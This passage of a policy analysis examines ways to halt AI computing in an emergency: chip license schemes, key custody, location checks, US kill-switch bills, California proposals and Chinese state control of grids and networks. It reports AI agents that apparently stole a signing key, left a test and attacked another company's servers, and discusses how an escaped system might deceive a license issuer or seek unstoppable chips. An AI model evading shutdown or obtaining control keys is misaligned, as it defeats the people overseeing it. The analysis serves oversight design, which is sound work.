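Shorter licenses allow a faster halt, but they also make an accidental outage at the issuer more harmful. If each license lasts for a time T and the issuer goes offline for a time d, a share d/T of the chips will stop, or all of them if d is longer than T. The table assumes a five-hour outage, about as long as Facebook's in 2021.

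| License length | Average time to stop | Longest time to stop | Chips that a five-hour outage at the issuer would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | All |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 21% |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 1 week | 3% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 0.7% |

Chips could avoid most accidental stops by renewing their licenses early. If each chip renewed a one-day license when half of it remained, every chip would have at least 12 hours left when an outage began, so a five-hour outage would stop none of them. But a deliberate halt would then take an average of 18 hours to stop a chip, instead of 12. Owners who could collect several licenses in advance would delay it further, so a new license should replace the old one rather than extend it.

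Ordinary servers could handle the renewals, since ten million chips with hourly licenses would need about 2,800 signatures a second. Deciding whom to refuse is harder. An issuer that approved every request automatically would be quick and cheap, but it would also keep renewing the license of a chip running a dangerous system until someone told the issuer to stop.

Copying a system's weights can take less than a minute over a fast connection, so even a one-hour license could expire too late to prevent it. But the copy would also need licensed chips to run. If every suitable accelerator required a license, the issuer could eventually stop even copies that nobody had found. This is the strongest argument for licensing. A stop command could work faster, with the license as a fallback for chips that don't respond.

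### How long it would take to equip the world's chips

Few owners would volunteer to install firmware that lets someone else stop their machines, so the feature would probably arrive mainly with new chips. Suppose the world's total computing power grows by a factor g each year, every new chip has the feature and nobody retires an old one. After n years the total is g<sup>n</sup> times the original amount, and the old chips still supply the original amount. The share of computing with the feature is therefore:

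1 − g<sup>−n</sup>

If g is 2.5, the share is 60% after one year, 84% after two and 94% after three. If g is 3, roughly the growth Epoch AI estimated for 2025, the share is 67% after one year and 89% after two. Retiring old chips would raise these figures.

These percentages make the change look more complete than it is, because the old chips don't disappear as their share falls. Even if every chip sold after 2025 had the feature, the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by then could still run over 100,000 copies of a model that fills one rack. Each year of delay multiplies the stock of old chips by g. If g is 2.5, a two-year delay leaves more than six times as much computing outside the system.

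The formula also holds only if all manufacturers take part. If only 90% of new computing power had the feature, the share would be 54% after one year and 76% after two, and it would never exceed 90%. CNAS recognized this problem and said that countries with access to the chips would need to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips included the mechanism. Chinese manufacturers would have little reason to add a feature whose keys Americans held.

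### Who would hold the keys

The signing key matters more than any other part of the system, because its holder decides which chips run. The holder could be the chip's manufacturer, a government or several parties who have to agree.

| Key holder | Advantage in an emergency | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | It has the technical staff, the chip records and a relationship with the customer | It may hesitate to stop paying customers, or its home government may order it to stop foreign ones |
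| Government | It doesn't need to persuade or compel a company | It could use the key for sanctions or political pressure |
| Quorum of several parties | No single party can misuse the key | The parties may not agree in time |

The manufacturer is the simplest choice to hold the key, since it already signs the firmware. But it must obey its own country's laws, so an order to Nvidia like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could stop machines in countries that had no say in the decision. Foreign customers might therefore be little better off with an American company holding the key than with the American government holding it.

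A quorum would use a threshold signature, which is valid only if enough parties contribute to it. If any three of five parties can renew a license, one or two can't stop the chips by refusing, because the others can still renew it. If three refuse, the license expires and the chips stop working. A thief would also need to steal three keys to issue a false license.

If all five had to sign, any one of them could stop every chip. The system would also be fragile. If each party's signing service were available 95% of the time and failures were independent, all five would be available at once only 77% of the time, while at least three would be available 99.9% of the time. Requiring three of the five signatures is better, but then a government couldn't order a halt on its own, even for chips on its own territory. Separate keys for each country's chips would restore that power, but they would make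 the system more complicated and lead to disputes over chips that cross borders.

Any such arrangement has to cover the key that signs firmware updates as well as the one that signs licenses. If five countries shared control of the licenses but Nvidia alone could replace the firmware, Nvidia could remove the licensing check or change who controlled it. The 2025 proposal for flexible guarantees would make the whole system open source so that others could inspect it. This would help buyers find hidden functions in the published design, but they would still have to trust that the factory had built the chip to match.

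### Security objections

The most serious objection is that attackers would try to gain control of any mechanism that could stop millions of chips. An enemy government or a criminal group that stole the key could shut down banks and hospitals that depended on AI. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made this argument in a company statement on August 5, 2025, writing that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." He compared such a feature to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip whose keys the US government would have held. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned the project.

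Splitting the key and keeping each part in specialized hardware that never reveals it would both reduce the risk. The issuer could also limit how many chips anyone can stop within an hour. A license system is somewhat safer than a stop command here, because a thief could stop chips only by preventing the real issuer from renewing their licenses, and the issuer could renew them once the attack ended. A stolen or misused key could still do harm despite these measures. The objection seems strongest against a single key that can stop every chip at once, and weaker against a system that requires several keyholders to agree, keeps outages short and renews licenses early.

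Owners can also tamper with their own chips. A state with smuggled accelerators can spend months in a laboratory trying to remove the license check from a few of them, then apply any method that works to the rest. Multiple security blocks, sealed enclosures and inspections would make tampering harder, but a determined government might still unlock enough chips to run a model.

Emergency shutdown is an easier problem in this respect than export control. If a dangerous system has escaped from a developer that wants it stopped, it can attack software, but it can't open up a chip without human help. Blocking messages wouldn't keep its chip running either, because the chip stops if a renewal doesn't arrive. The system would have to obtain the signing key or deceive the issuer. OpenAI's agents stole a signing key from the company's own network in July 2026, so an issuer should keep its key away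 from any network an AI system could reach.

A bug in the license check could also stop chips that should keep running. If the flaw is in a chip's circuits, engineers may not be able to repair it after the chip is sold. Firmware is easier to repair, but attackers may try to change it too. An emergency override for hospitals and utilities would limit the harm from a mistaken shutdown, but it would also create a supply of chips that the authority couldn't stop. An AI system or its operator would have good reason to seek out those chips.

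### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a narrower use of the same technology in the *Chip Security Act*, which was introduced in the Senate on May 8, 2025, and in the House a week later. The bill is meant to keep advanced chips from reaching China through other countries. According to its original findings, better security would also allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

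The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Reports conflict on what that version would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a release from the House committee on China, reports that the Commerce Department would have to put location verification in place. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill would not force companies to include location tracking or remote disabling.

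The committee's text, quoted at length in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), supports ZDNet Korea's reading. Exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) likewise lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so it could require electronic location checks but wouldn't have to.

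The quoted provisions do not call for a way to disable a chip. Commerce would also assess "enhanced" mechanisms within two years of enactment, and could then take up to two more years to require any it found appropriate. A future administration might try to include remote disabling among these, but the process could take four years, and the committee changed "shall" to "may". ZDNet Korea reports that the commerce secretary could waive some of the rules to protect American competitiveness.

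The act would also do little to help in an emergency inside the United States, because it applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Most of the largest AI computers are there, so even a version of the act that required an off switch would not cover them unless Congress extended it to domestic sales.

Two smaller provisions could help with a halt. Companies would have to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when they find evidence of tampering. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that the record is optional. She is right that it would be valuable, because it would give officials an address and a company to call, which often take the longest to find.

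The act had not become law by early December 2026. Supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Huizenga had offered one version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which opens with an assessment of possible mechanisms. Lau, Frame and colleagues reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that lawmakers were circulating revised wording and that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the same bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The final wording could differ from the committee's.

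### What location checks can do

Jacob Feldgoise and his colleagues at the Georgetown research group CSET compared ways to check where a chip is, and he explained the results in an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). They looked at physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and three kinds of electronic location check, and asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

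A ping-based check measures how long a signal takes to travel from the chip to a trusted server and back. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away:

200 km per ms × 10 ms / 2 = 1,000 km

The real distance is usually much shorter than the distance calculated from the reply time, because cables take detours and routers add delays. An owner can make a chip appear farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near its approved site, as long as nobody has copied the key the chip uses to sign its replies. If a chip doesn't answer, the check shows only that something is wrong.

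CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. Feldgoise still wants inspections to follow up on suspicious results, and says ping-based checks have serious limitations. He expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says it is impossible to know how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

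The industry has disagreed about whether such checks are practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has a stake in the bill and Nvidia put nothing in writing, so his account is weak evidence by itself.

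Nvidia's actions have since made it more believable. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence so that they could show American auditors where their chips were. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about chips reaching China. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if all were Blackwell chips, they would equal only about 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

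Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell such a customer more chips, but it could not use Fleet Intelligence to turn off chips the customer already had.

### Why China objected

China's government reacted to the possibility of remote shutdown well before any law required even a location check. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The US government had blocked its sale in April and had recently agreed to allow it again. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the chip and submit supporting documents. It cited American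 lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was already mature.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any such backdoor, and published Reber's statement five days later. The Chinese regulator did not publicly demonstrate one. China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, so the summons doesn't prove that officials believed the H20 had a kill switch. But it shows that a proposal in Washington can damage a product's reputation abroad before anyone has built the proposed feature.

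Nvidia's 2025 statement and 2026 announcement are compatible, because reporting a chip's location is different from disabling it. A foreign buyer may still see location reporting as a step toward remote disabling. The buyer already depends on Nvidia for updates because the firmware is signed, and a location service adds a regular connection to Nvidia's servers. To build a license system from signed firmware and this connection, Nvidia would need new firmware that stopped the chip unless it received approval from the servers. A buyer could refuse to install that update, but might then lose security fixes and support for new software.

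A remote off switch would probably give Washington little influence over China. The Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, but Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then and that Nvidia later halted shipments of its H200 to China. Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centers in August as near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. An off switch in next year's American chips would therefore reach few machines in China apart from any smuggled in, and the buyers of smuggled machines would have the strongest motive to remove it.

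## Private control in the United States, state control in China

Private companies control most of the means of stopping AI computing in the United States. To use them, the government has to persuade the companies, rely on laws meant for other purposes, or go to court. China's government owns the power grids and telecom networks, but private companies run most of the leading Chinese models and much of the cloud. Chinese officials could therefore probably cut electricity or foreign connections faster than American officials, but they have a smaller advantage in stopping a particular model.

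The table lists the main holders of each lever and the authorities that have some power over them. These authorities do not always have clear power to order an AI halt.

| Lever | Main American holders | Who can instruct them | Main Chinese holders | Who can instruct them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, all private companies | Courts, and the Commerce Department where export controls apply | DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, mostly private | The Cyberspace Administration and other regulators |
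| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, all private | Courts | Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, which are private, and the clouds of three state telecom operators | Regulators and police, and for the telecom clouds also the state as owner |
| Electricity | Mostly investor-owned utilities such as Dominion Energy, some public utilities, and nonprofit grid operators such as PJM and ERCOT | State and federal energy regulators and the Energy Department, mainly to protect the grid, and courts | State Grid, China Southern Power Grid and Inner Mongolia Power, all state-owned | Central and provincial governments, and the grid companies' own dispatch centers |
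| Network | Carriers such as Lumen, Cogent, AT&T and Verizon, and exchange operators such as Equinix, all private | Courts, and the president in a war or threat of war | China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile, all state-controlled | The industry ministry, and the State Council for regional restrictions |
| Chip | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, with no known remote off switch | Commerce controls exports but can't disable chips | Huawei, Cambricon and other designers, with no known remote off switch, and Nvidia for imported chips | Nobody is known to be able to disable them |

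### Exceptions to private control in the United States

Some of the US electricity supply is publicly owned. Colossus 1 in Memphis gets its grid power from Memphis Light, Gas and Water, which belongs to the city and buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation.

Public ownership might not make a shutdown there any quicker. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft*, a 1978 case about household bills, the Supreme Court ruled against the same utility. Because the utility was a public body, the Constitution required it to give customers notice and a chance to dispute a bill before cutting them off. Courts usually allow faster action in an emergency, but this constitutional requirement would not apply to a private utility.

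The grid operators PJM and ERCOT direct the flow of electricity but don't own the lines, so they would have to instruct the lines' owner to disconnect a site. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees PJM, while Texas regulators oversee most of what ERCOT does.

The broadest federal power over networks dates from the 1930s and 1940s. Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a state or threat of war. A lawyer could argue that this covers an AI system that a foreign government was using to attack the country, but the argument would be much weaker if an American company had lost control of its own system. Congress considered a separate emergency power over the internet in 2010 but abandoned it, partly because of concerns about free speech and creating a single point of failure, according to Reason's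 *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it.

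The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing, at American cloud prices, to develop. The bill applies to any company that operates such a system or a product that includes one, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department could change these definitions by rule.

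Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. An emergency order would work like this:

1. The secretary of homeland security consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
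2. The secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable. It has to preserve the model weights and operating records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied.
4. The department checks this through records, an audit or an inspection, and reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the department has five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The order stays in force meanwhile. The company can also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

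A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. One that barely met the annual revenue threshold of $500 million would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the fine would be ruinous. The fine would put less pressure on the largest developers.

A covered incident includes any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which could be read to cover ordinary malfunctions. It also includes interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, and unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. But the incident must have already occurred, and outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

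The testing exception could exclude the incident that prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they broke into another company's servers. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so the government might have to argue this point during an emergency. Congress could fix this by stating that the exception ends when a system reaches computers outside the test.

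The bill covers model controls and a small part of cloud controls. As well as developers, a cloud company that sells access to someone else's model could qualify as an operator. This matters for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, where OpenAI has no operational control. However, the bill does not require a cloud company to suspend a customer that brings its own model, or give the department power over utilities, network carriers or chip makers.

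The bill would therefore do little in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case of an adapted model in a colocation data center. The mid-sized firm running the model would probably earn too little to be covered, and the bill doesn't mention the company that runs the building.

As of November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on January 3. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November, so he will have more influence if the bill has to be reintroduced in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. He also has a Republican ally in Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Both men back a kill switch as an alternative to slowing AI development, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

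### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The company would decide when to use the switch, and the government could not operate it.

On September 16, Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that such an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for analyzing prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name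 on September 24, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*.

Kennedy's bill covers only the model lever and applies only to developers. It would help in cases where a company hadn't built a reliable way to stop its own model, but not where the company had one and refused to use it or didn't realize that it should.

### California's order and recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of September 18 directed state agencies to speed up two new laws on independent AI auditing and gave officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend further changes, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The order did not require anyone to install a kill switch. One idea under study was a switch whose effectiveness an independent organization would continually verify, according to Random Lengths News'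 *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

The resulting report recommends letting state officials order a shutdown themselves if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an account by the Anadolu news agency, the order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed.

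Unlike the federal bill, California's plan would let officials act before an incident happens. It would also cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

OpenAI's alert of June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, suggests why that deadline matters. If the company had treated the alert as a reportable incident, a 48-hour deadline would have expired on June 29, well before the attack, but a 15-day deadline would have expired on July 12, after it had begun. A shorter deadline alone would not have helped, however, because OpenAI's staff thought the alert was harmless.

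The recommendations have no legal force until legislators adopt them. On November 23, Newsom said his administration had drafted the necessary bills, and he asked legislators to pass them within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has also promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", so the plan could still become law if legislators miss the deadline.

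California can target a developer with an order wherever its models run. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and staff there could stop models running in Texas or Virginia. A California order to the data centers would be much harder to enforce, because most of the large AI sites Epoch AI has found are in other states.

Congress could also limit what California may do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on advanced AI, would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It doesn't clearly rule out a state shutdown order, but it could block the reports and audits that officials would use to decide when to issue one. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed preserving stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

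| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Who could order a halt | Levers it reaches | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Secretary of homeland security | Model, and cloud where the provider sells access to a model | Large commercial operators of AI systems, mostly developers |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate, with a House bill of the same name introduced | The company itself | Model | Developers |
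| Newsom's order of September 18 | In force, with the experts' report complete | Nobody | None | State agencies |
| California's recommendations | Draft bills awaiting the legislature | State officials, subject to court review | Model | Developers |

### The arguments over a mandatory switch

Lieu argues that because AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, the government needs clear authority and a clear process for stopping it. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an op-ed posted by his office, observes that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the bill as a commonsense safeguard (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also backed human-controlled kill switches for agents.

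Many Americans also share at least the general concern about AI. Frazier cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. These results don't show how many of them trust the government to choose which model to stop.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use a federal switch immediately against a cyber intrusion, the kind of emergency the bill is meant for. OpenAI's slow response to its own agents partly supports his view, because the department would have depended on OpenAI for information.

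Thierer also expects a "false baseline of safety", in which companies build what the law requires and stop competing to do better. This is a real risk if inspectors only check that a shutdown button exists. The risk is smaller if the company must regularly show that the button stops every copy of the model within a set time, including those in internal tests. California's recommendations come closer to this than the federal bill because they would require large developers to demonstrate a shutdown.

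Other critics think a switch would stop too little or too much. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is on phones, laptops and many networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. This is a good argument against relying on a developer's switch alone, but most users of the leading closed models still depend on servers run by the developer or a cloud partner. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, worries that businesses could lose an essential model overnight. The federal bill addresses this by requiring the department to consider critical infrastructure and backup versions. Bill Gates has called a kill switch "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026), but the two measures complement each other.

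The danger of abuse is probably the critics' best argument. Thierer calls a government switch over any communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". A secretary who can stop a popular AI model could do so to punish a company or suppress the model's answers. The federal bill's safeguards, a report to Congress and court review, mostly operate after the shutdown. The bill would protect better against abuse if it required independent evidence of danger before the order, or if the order expired after a few days unless a judge extended it.

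Companies could still face government shutdowns if the bill were rejected. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to get Anthropic to withdraw two models, under a law that does not mention AI emergencies. A law written for such emergencies could at least define them and the company's right to appeal. But the bill would leave the export powers in place, so an administration could still choose whichever law gave it more freedom.

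### What the Chinese state owns

China has three main grid companies. State Grid belongs entirely to the central government and supplies more than a billion people. China Southern Power Grid serves Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan, and its shareholders include the central government, the Guangdong and Hainan governments and a state-owned insurer. Inner Mongolia Power belongs to the regional government and supplies western Inner Mongolia.

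These three companies cover all eight computing hubs that the central government approved for its "East Data, West Computing" program. The 2022 program encourages companies to put data centers in western regions with cheap land and energy. The United States has nearly 3,000 electric utilities, so an American planner would need a much longer list of contacts.

The State Council's 1993 rules on grid dispatching require lower dispatch centers to obey higher ones, which gives Beijing a chain of command down to local substations. Dispatchers normally use it to balance the grid.

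The central government controls China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile. The Telecommunications Regulations require international communications to pass through gateways approved by the industry ministry, and the three operators run the main ones, in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. A private data center can't legally build its own connection abroad. If the gateways were shut down, machines inside China could still communicate with each other.

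The three operators also sell cloud computing and together hold a large share of the Chinese market. But Alibaba has the largest cloud business, and Tencent and Huawei are among its main competitors. Alibaba and Tencent have private shareholders, while Huawei says its employees own it through a trade union body. ByteDance, which runs one of China's most popular chatbots, also has large data centers.

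The state influences these companies without owning them. In 2021, for instance, a state-backed fund bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and obtained a board seat. Regulators also control the licenses the companies need. Executives in China would find it much harder to refuse an emergency order than executives at Google or Amazon would. But the company's own engineers would still have to find the right machines and switch them off, as in the United States.

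A national computing network could eventually help officials find those machines. In May 2025, the industry ministry published a plan to connect public computing resources across China by 2028, using common identifiers and standards so that customers can find and use capacity in different places. The network could also show which sites have spare accelerators. But officials couldn't use it to halt all computing nationwide, because the ability to send work to a data center doesn't include the ability to stop everything already running there. Companies may also keep the clusters that train or run their own models outside the network.

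### Chinese emergency powers

Chinese law gives officials broader emergency powers over networks and electricity than American law does. The Cybersecurity Law (Article 58 in the original 2016 text) lets authorities temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area to protect national security and public order during a major public security incident. The State Council, China's cabinet, must decide on or approve the restriction.

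China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, also lets the government handling a public security incident control the supply of electricity, fuel, gas and water in a specified area. American officials have no comparably explicit power to cut off one data center. Both Chinese provisions seem to be written for riots and terrorist attacks, so it is unclear whether they would cover an AI system that had escaped control. Chinese courts rarely obstruct the central government in an emergency, so this ambiguity would probably cause less delay than a similar one in the United States.

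Officials can also act directly against the developer. Under China's 2023 rules for generative AI services, regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The order would stop the copies that the provider hosts, but not copies that other people have downloaded. That is a large gap, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and other leading Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights.

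Chinese leaders have begun to treat AI as a possible source of emergencies. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should build systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. The national emergency plan, revised that year, mentions AI safety. In September 2025, China's main cybersecurity standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework includes preventing loss of control among its principles but is not legally binding. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for better AI risk monitoring and safety supervision.

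None of these texts sets out a public procedure for stopping a runaway model across developers, clouds and grid companies. The closest is the Cyberspace Administration's 2017 national plan for cybersecurity incidents, which divides incidents into four levels and calls for a national command center for the most serious. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a significant cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators have had four hours. These deadlines are far shorter than the 15 days in the American bill, but they don't cover AI failures that aren't cybersecurity incidents.

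### Whether state ownership makes a halt faster

The comparison below assumes officials already know which system they want to stop. It relies on past cases and judgment because neither country has publicly tested such a halt.

| Lever | United States | China | Probably faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Hours if the developer agrees, with no tested route if it refuses | Hours, since regulators can suspend a service | Similar with a willing developer, China with an unwilling one |
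| Cloud | Minutes once the provider decides, but possibly days of legal argument first | Minutes once the provider acts, with less room to refuse | China if the provider objects |
| Electricity | No clear legal route for an AI emergency | A day or two in past cases | China, but backup power remains |
| Network | Minutes for each provider, with many providers to persuade | Minutes to hours at the international gateways | China for foreign connections, less clear for one building |
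| Chip | No known off switch | No known off switch | Neither |

The best Chinese precedent for cutting power to computers is the campaign against cryptocurrency mining. On May 21, 2021, a State Council committee called for a crackdown. Four weeks later, on June 18, authorities in Sichuan ordered power companies to cut off 26 suspected mining projects within two days. In August 2022, during a severe power shortage, Sichuan gave factories in most of the province about a day's notice to stop production.

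Both cases were easier than stopping AI would be. Cryptocurrency mines often have no backup generators, because their owners lose only some income when the power fails. A large AI data center could keep running on diesel generators. Chinese authorities could send police faster than American officials could get a court order, but they would still need someone who knew how to turn off the racks.

The mining campaign also shows how local interests can defeat a national order. Xiao Yi, the Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, protected a mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity. According to Chinese state media, he had officials hide this by falsifying statistics and reclassifying the company's power use. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023 for bribery and abuse of power. His punishment may deter others, but the company had operated for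 about four years.

Some miners also resumed work in secret. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of worldwide Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July 2021 and was back above 20% by September. The estimate relies on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so it may exaggerate both the drop and the recovery. Still, the Chinese government evidently couldn't find every computer it wanted to stop, even though it owned the grid. Provinces compete for AI data centers, which bring investment and tax revenue, so their officials could have similar reasons to underreport a problem.

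China's network controls can act very quickly. Early on August 20, 2025, China's censorship system disrupted all connections to foreign servers on port 443, the standard channel for encrypted websites, for 74 minutes. Researchers at GFW Report, who documented the disruption, couldn't tell whether it was a test or an error. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the authorities cut the region off from most of the internet for about ten months. Both events affected whole populations, and there is no public evidence that the same controls can quickly isolate one data center while keeping its neighbors online.

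Private Chinese developers have restricted their models simultaneously before. During the national university entrance exams in June 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the startup Moonshot AI disabled functions that could have answered photographed exam questions. It isn't clear whether officials ordered this. The episode shows that competing companies can coordinate a partial shutdown, but it is little evidence of how quickly they could do so without notice, because the exam dates were known long in advance.

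China may take longer to decide to act than to carry out the decision. Wuhan's lockdown in January 2020 began about eight hours after the city announced it, but more than three weeks after the city first reported a cluster of pneumonia cases. The mayor said afterward that he could release information only with authorization from above. The response to an AI emergency could be delayed in the same way if local officials hesitated to report it, or if several ministries waited for the State Council. The one-hour reporting rule is meant to prevent such delays, but officials may still be afraid to report bad news.

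Foreign-made chips cause a different kind of delay, because Chinese officials may not know where all of them are. Epoch AI's estimates imply that smuggled chips made up roughly a quarter to three fifths of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their owners might tell Chinese officials about them, but because importing them broke American law, the owners would have good reason to keep them off any list the American government might see.

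In the United States, the speed of a halt depends mostly on whether the company agrees. Suppose that a willing developer takes one hour to stop a model, that a court needs three days to compel an unwilling one, and that Chinese authorities always take 12 hours. If p is the share of emergencies in which the American developer agrees, the average American time is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 72 hours

This is less than 12 hours if p is above about 0.85. The numbers are invented, but they show why both sides can seem right. If p were only 0.6, the American system would still be faster in the typical case, but much slower on average because a minority of cases would go to court.

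The AI Kill Switch Act would shorten the American delay for the companies it covers, because they would have to obey an order before appealing it. The three days in court would remain for utilities, carriers, colocation operators and smaller AI companies, which the act would not cover.

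## Data centers in third countries

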